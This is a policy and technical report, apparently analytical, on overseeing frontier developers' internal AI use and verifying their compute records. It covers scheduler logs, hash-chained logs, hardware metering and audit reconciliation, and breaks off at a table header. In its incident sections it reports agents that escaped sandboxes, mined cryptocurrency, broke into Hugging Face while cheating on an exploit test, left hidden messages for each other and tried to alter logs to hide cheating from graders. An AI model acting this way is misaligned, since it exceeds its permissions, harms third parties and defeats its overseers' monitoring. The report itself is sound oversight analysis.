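The scheduler's history does not show what a model did. *AI Agent Escaped Its Sandbox, Opened SSH Tunnels, and Mined Crypto*, a post on a website about AI tools, describes an experimental agent called ROME that opened a hidden connection to an outside server and mined cryptocurrency on the GPUs meant for its training. The scheduler would presumably have recorded an ordinary training job, with the expected number of GPUs reserved for the expected time.

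Logs of agents' actions would show more, but they can be enormous. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions that its agents made in August 2026. A real-time monitor blocked about 0.002% of them, or over 20,000. A separate system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read the 50 or so with the highest priority. An overseer would have to search such logs by model, team and permission, which is possible only if the developer recorded those details with each action.

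### One checkpoint, three uses

Suppose the developer of Atlas 2 runs 100 copies of an unreleased checkpoint on 800 accelerators, eight per copy. Safety staff are testing how well the model finds software vulnerabilities. A data team is using it to write programming problems for the next model, and research engineers are using it as an agent that edits code and runs experiments. Software called a router sends each request to whichever copy is free.

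The same serving jobs handle all this work, and the scheduler probably lists them under the account of the team that runs the servers. These jobs use 19,200 accelerator-hours a day. The next table divides those hours in proportion to tokens, using invented figures, and lists the evidence that would identify each use.

| Use | Tokens per day | Accelerator-hours | Identifying evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
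| Evaluation | 2 billion | 1,920 | An evaluation run number; a grading program receives the output |
| Training data | 14 billion | 13,440 | The output goes into a dataset that a training job later reads |
| Research agents | 4 billion | 3,840 | Credentials for changing code and submitting jobs |

The division is rough, because a model generally needs more chip time to write a token than to read one, and agents read a lot. But it is much better than assigning all the hours to one purpose.

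The requests can look alike too. In each case a program may send the checkpoint a coding task and some tools, and get back a long series of commands. The data team might even save whole agent sessions as training examples. If each group had its own servers, the scheduler would have separate entries for them, but the entries would differ only in the account and the name someone chose for the job.

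The easiest remedy is to label each request with its purpose. Labeling the serving job would not be enough because the three groups share it. But staff choose the labels, and a developer near a compute threshold might prefer "evaluation" to "synthetic data" because the European Commission counts only the second. The purpose can also change later if a team trains a model on saved evaluation transcripts. The request log should therefore also record which credentials the model had and where its output went. These are harder to get wrong by accident because the work depends on them.

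If an agent submits a job using a researcher's login, Slurm will record the researcher as the user, and the job history will not show that an AI model started the job. Developers could avoid this by giving each agent its own account, linked to the person responsible for that agent.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's technical report on the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, describes what was running and how the company worked out what happened.

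The two OpenAI models involved were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards so that the test would measure the models' full ability. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release and only a few of its staff used. The other model was GPT-5.6 Sol, with fewer safeguards than the version customers had. The agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online, and guessed that Hugging Face might host some.

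| Date | What OpenAI found | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected scanning of the internal network, which responders linked to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had gained administrator access to an internal service that supplies software packages | Took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials; resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July |
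| 19 July | An alert about unusual account activity led to another ExploitGym run | Investigated, then stopped the active ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | Files the agents had stored in an outside account contained Hugging Face credentials | Contacted Hugging Face |
| 29 July | One more checkpoint from the research model's family was still running | Shut it down |

The agents reached the internet on 8 July and broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data.

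The companies made the connection by comparing records, and neither could have made it from its own logs alone. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found. Its investigators had also come across the address of OpenAI's package service and the same outside account.

Scheduler records would have helped with a smaller part of the work. Responders had to link alerts to particular evaluation runs, and a list of running jobs could have helped them do that. But the job history would have shown only that evaluations were running on the machines reserved for them, not what the agents were doing.

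Many research workloads shared a credential for the package service by design, which made the agents harder to trace. An overseer could not have told these workloads apart in a log that identified users by credential. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads after the July outage. In May, during training runs, the agents had started using the service to leave messages for each other. An overseer who dated internal use from the first serving job after training could have missed this period.

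The checkpoint found on 29 July is a good argument for a complete model registry. OpenAI had reported that all workloads using that model family were shut down by 23 July, but it had missed this checkpoint, which received little traffic. Comparing every running job with a full list of the family's checkpoints should have revealed it, however few requests it was handling. OpenAI also stopped training and running models derived from the research model, and identifying those models requires lineage records like those described in the previous section.

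The company is now building tools to find and stop evaluations across the business by type of workload, agent or test. It has also expanded its monitoring of models' written reasoning, and says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

The News International's *OpenAI reveals how much researchers spend on AI coding* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks after its agents broke into internal research infrastructure in July, and cut one class of GPU allocation by 59%. If the jobs were reliably labelled, an auditor could check both claims against scheduler records and usage accounts by looking for a two-week gap in reinforcement learning jobs and comparing the allocation before and after.

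Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) describes another escape that summer. The day before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, it said it had paused a pre-release model after the model got out of its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and posted to GitHub, a website for sharing code.

### Why California's law did not cover it

California said that the Hugging Face hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, which the law defines as a risk that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause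 over $1 billion in damage. The agents took credentials, code and data, and nobody has reported an injury.

Another part of the definition might have come closer to applying. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour. The deception must also show a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI found that its models had sometimes tried to alter their outputs or message logs to hide cheating from automated graders. But the attempts it observed did not change the logs its graders and monitors saw, so the state's reading seems reasonable.

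Sam McCandlish of Anthropic blamed the law's compute threshold for the gap. OpenAI's report describes the research model only as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which does not establish whether either model took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Lowering the threshold would not have made the incident reportable, because the harm test would still have applied.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Gavin Newsom had made a mistake in vetoing Wiener's earlier, broader bill. OpenAI also wanted a stronger law, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that in September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed. The Carnegie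 Endowment's *Trust but Verify* concludes that California will need to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

Widening the definition would help, but a report needs to include very little. A developer gives the date, explains why the incident qualifies, describes it in a short statement and notes whether it involved internal use. The developer does not have to list the checkpoints that were running or keep the logs for investigators, though those were the records that mattered in the Hugging Face case.

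### Duties on internal use

SB 53 covers internal use in other ways. The largest developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and how they review those risks before using a model extensively inside the company. Every three months, or on another schedule they set, they must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. A developer could write an adequate summary without saying how many unreleased models it was running.

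Signatories to the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to keep more useful records. They agree to account for every stored copy of an unreleased model's weights in a secure internal registry, and to limit and review access to the weights. An auditor could use the registry to find where the weights are, though not necessarily which copies are running. Signatories also agree to send the AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk, describing how they have used it, including any use in developing or evaluating other models. This report is due when they put the model on the market, so a model that stays inside the company may never have one.

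The code's incident rules fit the Hugging Face case better than California's do. A signatory should send an initial report within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, even if no one was hurt.

Whether EU law covers this kind of testing is disputed. The AI Act does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. In October 2026 The Next Web reported that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, and that some lawyers thought the exemption covered such testing. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned formal investigations of both companies, possibly starting that month.

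The exemption seems strongest for OpenAI's research model, which the company did not intend to release. It is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI was already selling a version of that model. The Act also requires some developers to notify the Commission during training, so it can't exempt everything that happens before release. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions either, but the Act's definition of such testing seems to assume that the developer planned it, and OpenAI had not planned any.

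If internal request logs showed that staff were using an unreleased model for everyday work, its developer would find it harder to claim that the model was still only in testing.

None of these rules requires a developer to measure how much of its research AI now does. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* warns that evidence on this comes almost entirely from "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. In October 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring developers to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, reports that the framework would give the federal government a closer look at AI's role. At the time, a task force under Jay Clayton was shaping the government's relationship with developers. Such a disclosure rule would need an agreed measure of AI's role, and the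 companies' own measures differ a good deal.

### Measuring AI's share of AI research

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate is one of three measurements in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The others cover the oversight of AI agents and the division of compute.

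According to IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's internal work records, Slack messages and other documents. It sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, with 378 at the most detailed. Claude then researched how staff carried out these tasks and how much AI was involved, and a separate Claude model graded the level of automation.

The grades follow a scale from Epoch AI, which runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (AI works entirely on its own). At level 4, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise. Claude did not reach level 5 in any of the work Anthropic measured, but more than 90% of it was at least a collaboration between Claude and a person.

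Claude's share of the work depends on how one weights the tasks. Suppose Claude leads 26 tasks out of 100. Those 26 would each take a person two hours, and the other 74 would take six hours each. Claude's share is then 26% of the tasks but only about 10% of the hours. A company could also weight tasks by their importance to the next model, but that would be harder to do objectively.

A larger worry is that Claude supplied both the research and the grades, and two Claude models could easily share the same mistaken idea of what it means to lead a task. The method also starts from written records, so it may miss decisions made in conversation, which are probably among those people still lead.

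An auditor could test parts of the estimate against usage accounting. A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months should have come with a steep increase in agent use, particularly in the teams whose work received the highest grades. If a team's token count had barely changed, the auditor would have good reason to question that team's grades.

However, an auditor could not confirm from token counts that Claude was leading. Two researchers whose agents each process five million tokens in a day could have identical usage accounts, even if one sets a goal in the morning and checks the result in the evening while the other corrects the agent every few minutes. The request logs would show how often each person stepped in, but an auditor might still need to ask who chose the experiment and who interpreted the result.

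Outsiders could run a better check by grading a random sample of the tasks themselves, using the request logs and work records. With 200 tasks, weighted equally, the margin of error on a figure of 26% would be about six percentage points either way. That is precise enough to tell 26% from 10%, and grading the sample would take far less work than grading all 15,000 tasks.

An auditor could check Anthropic's compute measurement more directly with usage accounting, because job records show where the accelerator-hours went. Anthropic compared the compute used for AI development and for safety research over one week, 13 to 20 July. The auditor could repeat the calculation and see whether that week was typical, though the result would still depend on how staff had labelled the jobs. Anthropic cautions that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so its share of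 compute is not a good measure of the effort going into safety research.

OpenAI has published figures that are closer to ordinary usage accounts. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that the company's median researcher generated more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens*, reports that OpenAI's researchers use about $600 of tokens a day, and a few use more than ten times that. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* values the usage at the prices OpenAI charges its customers, so a price cut would lower the dollar figure even if token use stayed the same. An overseer should therefore also ask for token counts for each model.

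The company also reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, a figure Constantin (2026) cites in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that people still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, so the ratio does not mean that agents do three-quarters of the research. In a November follow-up, OpenAI also compared agent usage with the cost of human labour and looked at how researchers spend their time, which gives a fuller picture than token counts alone.

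Even an accurate measure of AI's share would not show how much faster research was going. Anthropic had earlier suggested that doubling the overall pace of progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it had observed. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disputes this estimate and guesses that progress would double if staff worked about five times faster. Redwood Research thought better measurements would be "hard but doable".

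METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, attempted such a measurement at Anthropic between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR reviewed training compute, staffing data, staff surveys and the performance of released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the previous pace. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when it included other companies' models.

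Anthropic's models might have improved faster without any help from AI researchers if the company had simply started increasing its training compute faster. Compute records helped METR rule out this explanation with confidence, and it tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't repeat most of the analysis.

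## How far self-kept records can be trusted

Developers write and store most of the records described so far, and regulators have few other sources. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the US and the UK all rely on compute figures that developers report themselves, and that none has an independent technical way to check them. An overseer therefore needs to know how such a record could be wrong and whether anyone would detect the error.

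### Four kinds of fault

| Fault | Example | Who could cause it | What they would gain | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | An analyst uses a dashboard's 95% as model FLOP utilisation | Anyone who enters or processes the data | Nothing | A second calculation by someone else |
| Missing entry | Someone starts a training job directly on the servers | Administrators and staff with direct access to machines | A lower total, or a hidden project | Comparing recorded hours with the cluster's capacity |
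| False label | A team marks reinforcement learning samples as "evaluation" | Whoever submits the job, or a manager who sets the labels | A lower total with no gap in the hours | Records of where the output went |
| Later alteration | Someone edits a job's comment months after it ran | Database administrators | A lower total, once it is clear which jobs matter | A tamper-evident log |

Correcting honest errors should raise a developer's compute total about as often as it lowers it. If both were equally likely, ten corrections in a row would all lower the total only about once in a thousand times. An auditor should therefore ask to see the corrections as well as the final figure.

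Staff can also mislabel a job for reasons unrelated to regulation. A researcher might choose "evaluation" because those jobs get machines sooner. For a company near a threshold, the same label might also raise the share of compute it can report as safety work. False labels are probably the most worrying fault, because they require no special access and the accelerator-hours still add up to the correct total.

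### The case for trusting operational logs

Scheduler records are arguably more reliable than anything a company writes for a regulator. Software creates them automatically. The company keeps them for its own purposes, so the people who set them up had no reason to mislead an overseer. Employees also depend on them for billing and debugging, so a wrong entry is likely to cause trouble for someone who will complain.

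Scheduling software fills in only part of a job record. In Slurm, people fill in the fields that best identify the model, and an administrator can turn job records off.

A developer's staff check for some errors in its records much more carefully than others. A team will complain if finance charges it for 50,000 accelerator-hours it didn't use, but probably not if finance undercharges it by the same amount. Neither billing nor debugging depends on a job's purpose, so a false purpose label could survive years of daily use. Staff also check only the copy they use, so a developer could keep accurate records for its engineers and give an auditor an edited export.

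The argument that logs are reliable because they were kept for other purposes is the most fragile. It fails once the logs are used to decide a model's regulatory status. A job history from 2022 is good evidence partly because no law then attached duties to a compute total. Now the label on a job can help determine whether a model is counted as above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. A manager who knows this can tell staff which labels to use, making the record misleading without anyone altering the log afterwards.

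In their study of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs), devices for checking how accelerators are used, Petrie and Aarne describe a developer with its own data centre that reports using 80% of its compute for inference and 20% for training, when the whole site is working on one large training run. If the site had 10,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed for 30 days, the run would use about 1.03 × 10²⁵ operations, just above the EU threshold, but the developer would declare only 2.1 × 10²⁴ as training compute. The recorded jobs would still account for all 7.2 million available accelerator-hours, and every start and end time could be accurate.

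The developer would have to make 8,000 of those accelerators look like inference servers. It could start a thousand "serving" jobs with eight accelerators each, then connect them to one another for training. An auditor might ask for the matching request logs, so the developer would have to fake those too. This is feasible, but it takes far more work, and more people, than changing one job's comment.

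Petrie and Aarne also describe a developer that admits it is training but presents the parts of one large run as several unrelated runs. Its lineage records would then be false, even though each run was correctly labeled as training.

### How a tamper-evident log works

Tamper-evident logging is designed to let an auditor detect later changes to a log. Crosby and Wallach's design in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009) suits self-kept records well because it assumes that whoever keeps the log is completely untrustworthy. They aim for detection because they consider it impractical to stop such a party from changing its own files.

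The method relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a short, fixed-length code called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and a small change to the text gives a completely different one. When the scheduler writes an entry, the logging software hashes it together with the previous entry's hash. This chains the entries together, so the latest hash depends on every entry before it. The developer then signs the latest hash and files it with an outsider, such as a regulator.

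A toy hash chain can be checked by hand. It starts from zero, and each new hash comes from multiplying the previous one by 7, adding the job's accelerator-hours in thousands, and keeping the last three digits.

| Entry | Job | Original hours (thousands) | Original hash | Altered hours (thousands) | Recalculated hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pretraining | 295 | 295 | 295 | 295 |
| 2 | Reinforcement learning | 120 | 185 | 20 | 085 |
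| 3 | Evaluation | 64 | 359 | 64 | 659 |
| 4 | Synthetic data | 210 | 723 | 210 | 823 |

After the fourth job, the developer gives an auditor the last hash, 723. Months later, to lower its total, the developer changes the reinforcement learning job from 120 to 20. When the auditor recalculates the chain, the last hash is 823 instead of 723. The developer can update every hash in its own copy, but not the one the auditor holds.

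With this toy function, the developer could avoid detection by also changing the evaluation job to 764, which brings the last hash back to 723. Real hash functions make finding such a compensating change infeasible. They also cover the whole entry, so changing a label would alter the hash just as changing a number would.

Lodging hashes more often makes changes easier to locate and leaves fewer entries unprotected. If the auditor holds only the last hash, the mismatch shows that something changed but not what. With all four, the auditor could see that the change starts at entry 2. Entries added since the last lodging are unprotected, so a developer that had last lodged 359, after the third job, could delete the fourth unnoticed. Lodging a hash every hour would take very little effort.

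To check a chain, an auditor needs all the entries it covers, so the check is slow and reveals the developer's entire job history. Crosby and Wallach therefore use a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs. For four entries, the software hashes each one to get a, b, c and d. It then hashes a with b to get g, c with d to get h, and g with h to get the root, k, which the developer lodges.

To prove that the third entry is in the log, the developer shows the auditor that entry along with d and g. The auditor hashes the entry to get c, combines c with d to get h, and combines g with h. If the result is k, the auditor knows the entry is unchanged without having seen the other three. This method saves more data as the log grows. In a log of 80 million entries, Crosby and Wallach's prototype could prove that an entry was present with 3 kilobytes, while a chain would need about 800 megabytes.

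Certificate Transparency, a system for publicly logging the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, uses essentially the same tree. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) shows how an auditor can check that a log has only grown. If three entries are added to the original four, the new root is the hash of k and l, where l covers the new entries. An auditor who already has k needs only l to confirm that the first four are unchanged.

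Laurie and colleagues warn that a dishonest log operator could show different versions of the log to different people. A developer could likewise file one history with a European regulator and another with an American one, and each would pass when checked on its own. Regulators could prevent this by comparing the hashes they receive or by requiring the developer to publish them.

Tamper-evident logging should be fast enough for job records. Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled 1,750 entries a second on a single processor core. At that rate, it could process the four million jobs that Meta's engineers studied in under 40 minutes. Keeping up with more detailed logs is harder. In *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025) tested systems that record programs' requests to the operating system. Existing tamper-evident loggers lost up to 98% of entries under heavy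 load, while their own design lost almost none. A developer that wanted to protect a full record of its agents' actions would need to test whether its logger loses entries under heavy load.

### What the hashes leave unproved

A matching hash proves that an entry has not changed since the developer lodged it, but not that the entry was true. Crosby and Wallach acknowledge that a malicious user could put garbage into the log, which the system would then preserve unchanged. In the 80/20 example, the labels are false from the moment the jobs start, so every hash would match. A job that never had an entry would not affect the hashes.

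There is also a gap between a job's start and the moment its log entry is sealed. Zhao and colleagues try to make this gap too short for an intruder to exploit, but they assume that the machine's operator is honest until someone breaks in. A developer controls its machines from the beginning, so it could edit an entry before the logging software received it. An overseer should ask which threat a logging product was built for, because one designed to stop hackers may not stop the machine's owner from altering records.

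Even so, early commitment makes lying harder. Take the dataset that one team generated in January and the Atlas 2 team found in September. Lodged hashes would force the developer to decide in January which labels to falsify, instead of waiting until September and changing only the ones that matter. This does little against a company that planned the deception from the start, but it would catch one that was tempted late, which seems more likely.

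When correcting an honest mistake, the developer should leave the original entry in place and add a new one that gives the correction and the reason for it. An auditor could then also check whether the corrections all change the figures in the same direction.

### Operation counts signed by the hardware

A more ambitious proposal is for each accelerator to count its own operations and sign the result. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) describes the parts this would need. A meter counts the operations, and a counter that can only go up keeps the total even when the chip loses power. A security module then signs each reading with a private key stored on the chip. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the reading came from that chip and hasn't been changed since.

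Today's chips count operations mainly to help engineers debug programs, and O'Gara and colleagues note that users can reset the counters. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) reports that someone with full control of the server can also forge or suppress an H100's readings, and that the chip has no sealed log.

A signed count would replace the hardware-based calculation's estimates of peak speed and utilisation with a measurement. It would probably include the repeated operations that the European Commission lets developers leave out, so it might differ slightly from a total that excludes them. A bigger problem is that operations look the same in training and inference. In the 80/20 example, every chip could sign an accurate count while the developer lied about what the chips were doing.

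Petrie and Aarne's solution is to send operation counts along with the data. Each accelerator keeps a list of the accelerators whose work has reached it, with the number of operations each had performed. It attaches the list to any data it sends, and the recipient keeps the higher figure for each accelerator. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back. If each passed on a single running total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With separate figures, A has 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, for the correct total of 3,000.

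This would expose the 80/20 claim as false, because the 8,000 accelerators supposedly used for inference would appear in the finished model's list. Petrie and Aarne calculate that a list covering a million accelerators would take only about 30 megabytes.

A developer might still hide earlier work by saving a result and bringing it back later as outside data. Petrie and Aarne suggest having auditors certify that outside data came from people, or making the hardware wait before accepting it. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run and a three-month wait, a developer would need about 30 months to reach 10²⁷ by chaining runs. The method could also miss synthetic data that is generated and then discarded, because it never reaches the accelerators doing the training. The Commission's guidelines count discarded samples, so even perfect hardware could produce a lower total than they require.

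These counts can be used without revealing trade secrets. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining them into a signed claim that a model took fewer than a stated number of operations, without giving the exact figure. Sam McCandlish's statement about Anthropic's Claude models also gave only an upper limit, but it was backed only by his word.

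The technology is not ready. In April 2026, Ansari gave on-chip metering the second-lowest of four feasibility grades, which is for ideas that are technically plausible but have no working prototype. One design would use less than 1% of an H100's transistors, so time is a bigger obstacle than chip space. Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, but they estimate that chips with built-in checks would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of a manufacturer's work to displace older ones in frontier development. If a manufacturer started at the end of 2026, that would happen between 2030 and 2034. Devices added to existing chips could be quicker, perhaps taking two to four years if they proved easy to integrate.

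Some partial measures are closer, including the software mentioned earlier that records a model's training from a protected area of the hardware. Petrie and Aarne think this may be secure enough for domestic regulation, where a company would struggle to hide a major effort to break it. Monfared and colleagues are more sceptical, because researchers have broken Nvidia's version cheaply and Nvidia does not claim to protect against advanced physical attacks. They tested an alternative that requires no trust in the chip, in which an outsider sends it timed puzzles. Late answers suggest that the chip is busy with something else, but do not show what model it is working on.

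Cryptographers can also prove that a computation followed its declared steps without revealing the model or the data. But *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that these proofs still take a lot of computation to generate. They are therefore unlikely to cover a frontier training run soon.

### Organisational safeguards

Until better hardware arrives, trust in self-kept records depends largely on how many people would have to help falsify them and what they would risk. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) compared six approaches to verification and found that those based on personnel, such as whistleblower programmes and interviews, could be ready soonest. The paper deals with agreements between states, which can put far more pressure on their staff than a company can, so the same methods should work better in domestic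 regulation.

As a first step, a developer can prevent the team training a model from editing or deleting the records of its jobs. The security or finance department could run the accounting database, and the scheduler could send each entry directly to a second system that the training team cannot access. These measures protect the records from tampering by an employee or a single team, but they offer little protection if the company's leadership wants the records changed.

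Without a fixed retention rule, a developer can say that a missing record was deleted in a routine clean-up, and an auditor can't easily show otherwise. The rule can still allow some records to be deleted. Crosby and Wallach's tree lets the log's keeper delete old entries under an agreed rule and prove that it deleted nothing else. A regulator could, for example, let developers delete records of jobs under 100 accelerator-hours after two years, but require them to keep records of larger jobs for as long as any descendant of the model is in use.

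A named officer should sign the compute total. US law already requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to certify its financial reports, and they can face prosecution for knowingly certifying false ones. The signed compute statement should cover the counting rule, the list of clusters, and any period when job recording was turned off. Someone who is personally liable has a good reason to question the figure before signing, and cannot later excuse an error by saying that nobody had checked it.

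Penalties deter less if discovery is unlikely. For a developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, the EU's 3% fine for misleading information would be €600 million. If the company thought it had a 5% chance of being caught, the expected fine would be €30 million, and delaying a major model could easily cost more.

Whistleblowers can considerably raise the chance of exposing a false record. Suppose each person who knows about the record has a 5% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. With five people involved, the chance that at least one reports it is about 23%. With twenty, it is about 64%. In practice, colleagues influence each other, and a company would choose its accomplices for loyalty, which is why Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes unclear. Separate logs and an officer's signature still help, even when a determined company could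 get around them, because each adds people who would have to stay silent.

SB 53's whistleblower protections cover employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. That may not include the administrators who run the scheduler and would be the first to notice a deleted entry, although California's general whistleblower law covers a wider group. A reporting channel for compute records should explicitly include those administrators, the finance staff who reconcile the accounts, and any contractors who run the data centre.

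The number of potential witnesses may shrink as AI agents take over more of the work of starting, labelling and monitoring jobs. One manager could tell an agent to relabel a thousand jobs that several engineers would once have handled. Developers should therefore keep the instructions they give these agents, and lodge hashes of those too.

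## Checking the records against independent evidence

Locked logs and signed statements make a developer's records harder to change, but an auditor who sees only those records can't tell whether they cover everything the chips did. To check, the auditor needs a total for compute use from another source. Reconciliation means comparing that total with the one in the developer's records and explaining the difference.

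### Balancing the hours

The simplest independent total to check the records against is the cluster's capacity. Recorded jobs, idle time and repairs should add up to that capacity, apart from an unexplained remainder. The table shows this calculation over one year for a hypothetical fleet of 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, about the same as an H100.

| Entry | Accelerator-hours (millions) | Share |
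|---|---|---|
| Recorded jobs | 762.1 | 87% |
| Idle time | 70.1 | 8% |
| Repairs and testing | 35.0 | 4% |
| Unexplained remainder | 8.8 | 1% |
| Total available (100,000 × 8,760) | 876.0 | 100% |

A remainder of 1% looks harmless. But if those chips were running at 40% utilisation, they performed

(8.76 × 10⁶) × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

which is enough to take a model over the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

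At this speed, 10²⁵ operations take about 6.9 million accelerator-hours on a fleet of any size. That is 0.8% of the accelerator-hours available in a year to the fleet in the table, 8% for a fleet of 10,000 chips and 0.08% for a fleet of a million. A regulator should therefore set its tolerance in accelerator-hours, because a fixed percentage would allow the largest discrepancies at the largest developers.

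Even if everyone is honest, ordinary gaps in the records could use up that tolerance, so the accounts have to be nearly complete. In the earlier example of a requeued Slurm job, the standard query missed 163,840 accelerator-hours. About 42 such gaps in a year would add up to 6.9 million accelerator-hours. For comparison, Meta had 466 interruptions in 54 days.

Adding up the remainders over many months helps because accidental errors partly cancel out. They go in both directions, since double-counted hours make the remainder negative. If each month's error were random and typically about 1%, the error for the year would typically be about 0.3%. An unrecorded project that used 1% of the hours every month would still leave a gap of 1%.

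Idle time needs checking too. The developer recorded 70 million idle hours across the fleet, ten times the tolerance, and its records alone don't establish that the chips were doing nothing.

The balance works best when measured in accelerator-hours. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a version that counts operations, in which a data centre's operator shows that its declared and verified work leaves too little capacity for a prohibited training run. They warn that a developer could declare a run of 10²⁵ operations when the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵, because the chips repeated some calculations to save memory. An auditor counting accelerator-hours would not have to explain the difference, since the job held the same chips for the same time whichever figure is used.

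### The nuclear model

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, has long relied on this kind of balance. The operators of nuclear facilities keep the books, and inspectors take their own measurements. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines "material unaccounted for" as the difference between the amount in the books and the amount physically present:

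MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the stock at the beginning of the period, X is what came in, Y is what went out and PE is the stock at the end. A plant that starts with 500 kg, receives 200 kg and ships 180 kg should have 520 kg. If it measures 518 kg, then 2 kg is unaccounted for.

For things that inspectors can count, such as sealed fuel assemblies, the difference between the books and the count should be zero, and any other figure needs investigating. For powders and liquids, some difference is normal because measurements are imperfect. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 0.2% at a uranium enrichment plant and 1% at a plant that reprocesses plutonium. If a reprocessing plant handled 1,000 kg of plutonium a year, measurement error alone could easily put its books out by 10 kg, and the agency's rule of thumb is that 8 kg could be enough for a bomb. Large AI fleets have the same problem,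 since a small share of their total compute is a significant amount.

A cluster's chips can be counted, so a list of their serial numbers should match the hardware exactly. Hours of chip use are harder to match exactly, as with the weight of a powder, but the error comes from gaps in the records rather than from measurement.

According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), nuclear inspectors take quick, rough measurements of many containers to detect a large amount missing from a few. They then measure a random sample precisely to detect small amounts missing from many. For the most sensitive material, the IAEA aims for a 90–95% chance of detection.

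The analogy with material accounting fails at the closing stock. An inspector who doubts a measurement can weigh the material again, but nobody can recount last March's accelerator-hours, because unused hours can't be stored and using a chip leaves it unchanged. Someone outside the company therefore has to measure the chips' activity as it happens, or the auditor has to find a record that an outsider made for another purpose.

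*Computing power and the governance of artificial intelligence* points out that chips, unlike nuclear material, are not used up by the process they run, and that nuclear proliferation has no obvious parallel to the release of a model's weights. A finished model can be taken out of a building without removing any chips.

### What outside sources can confirm

| Source | What it can confirm | Precision | Intrusiveness |
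|---|---|---|---|
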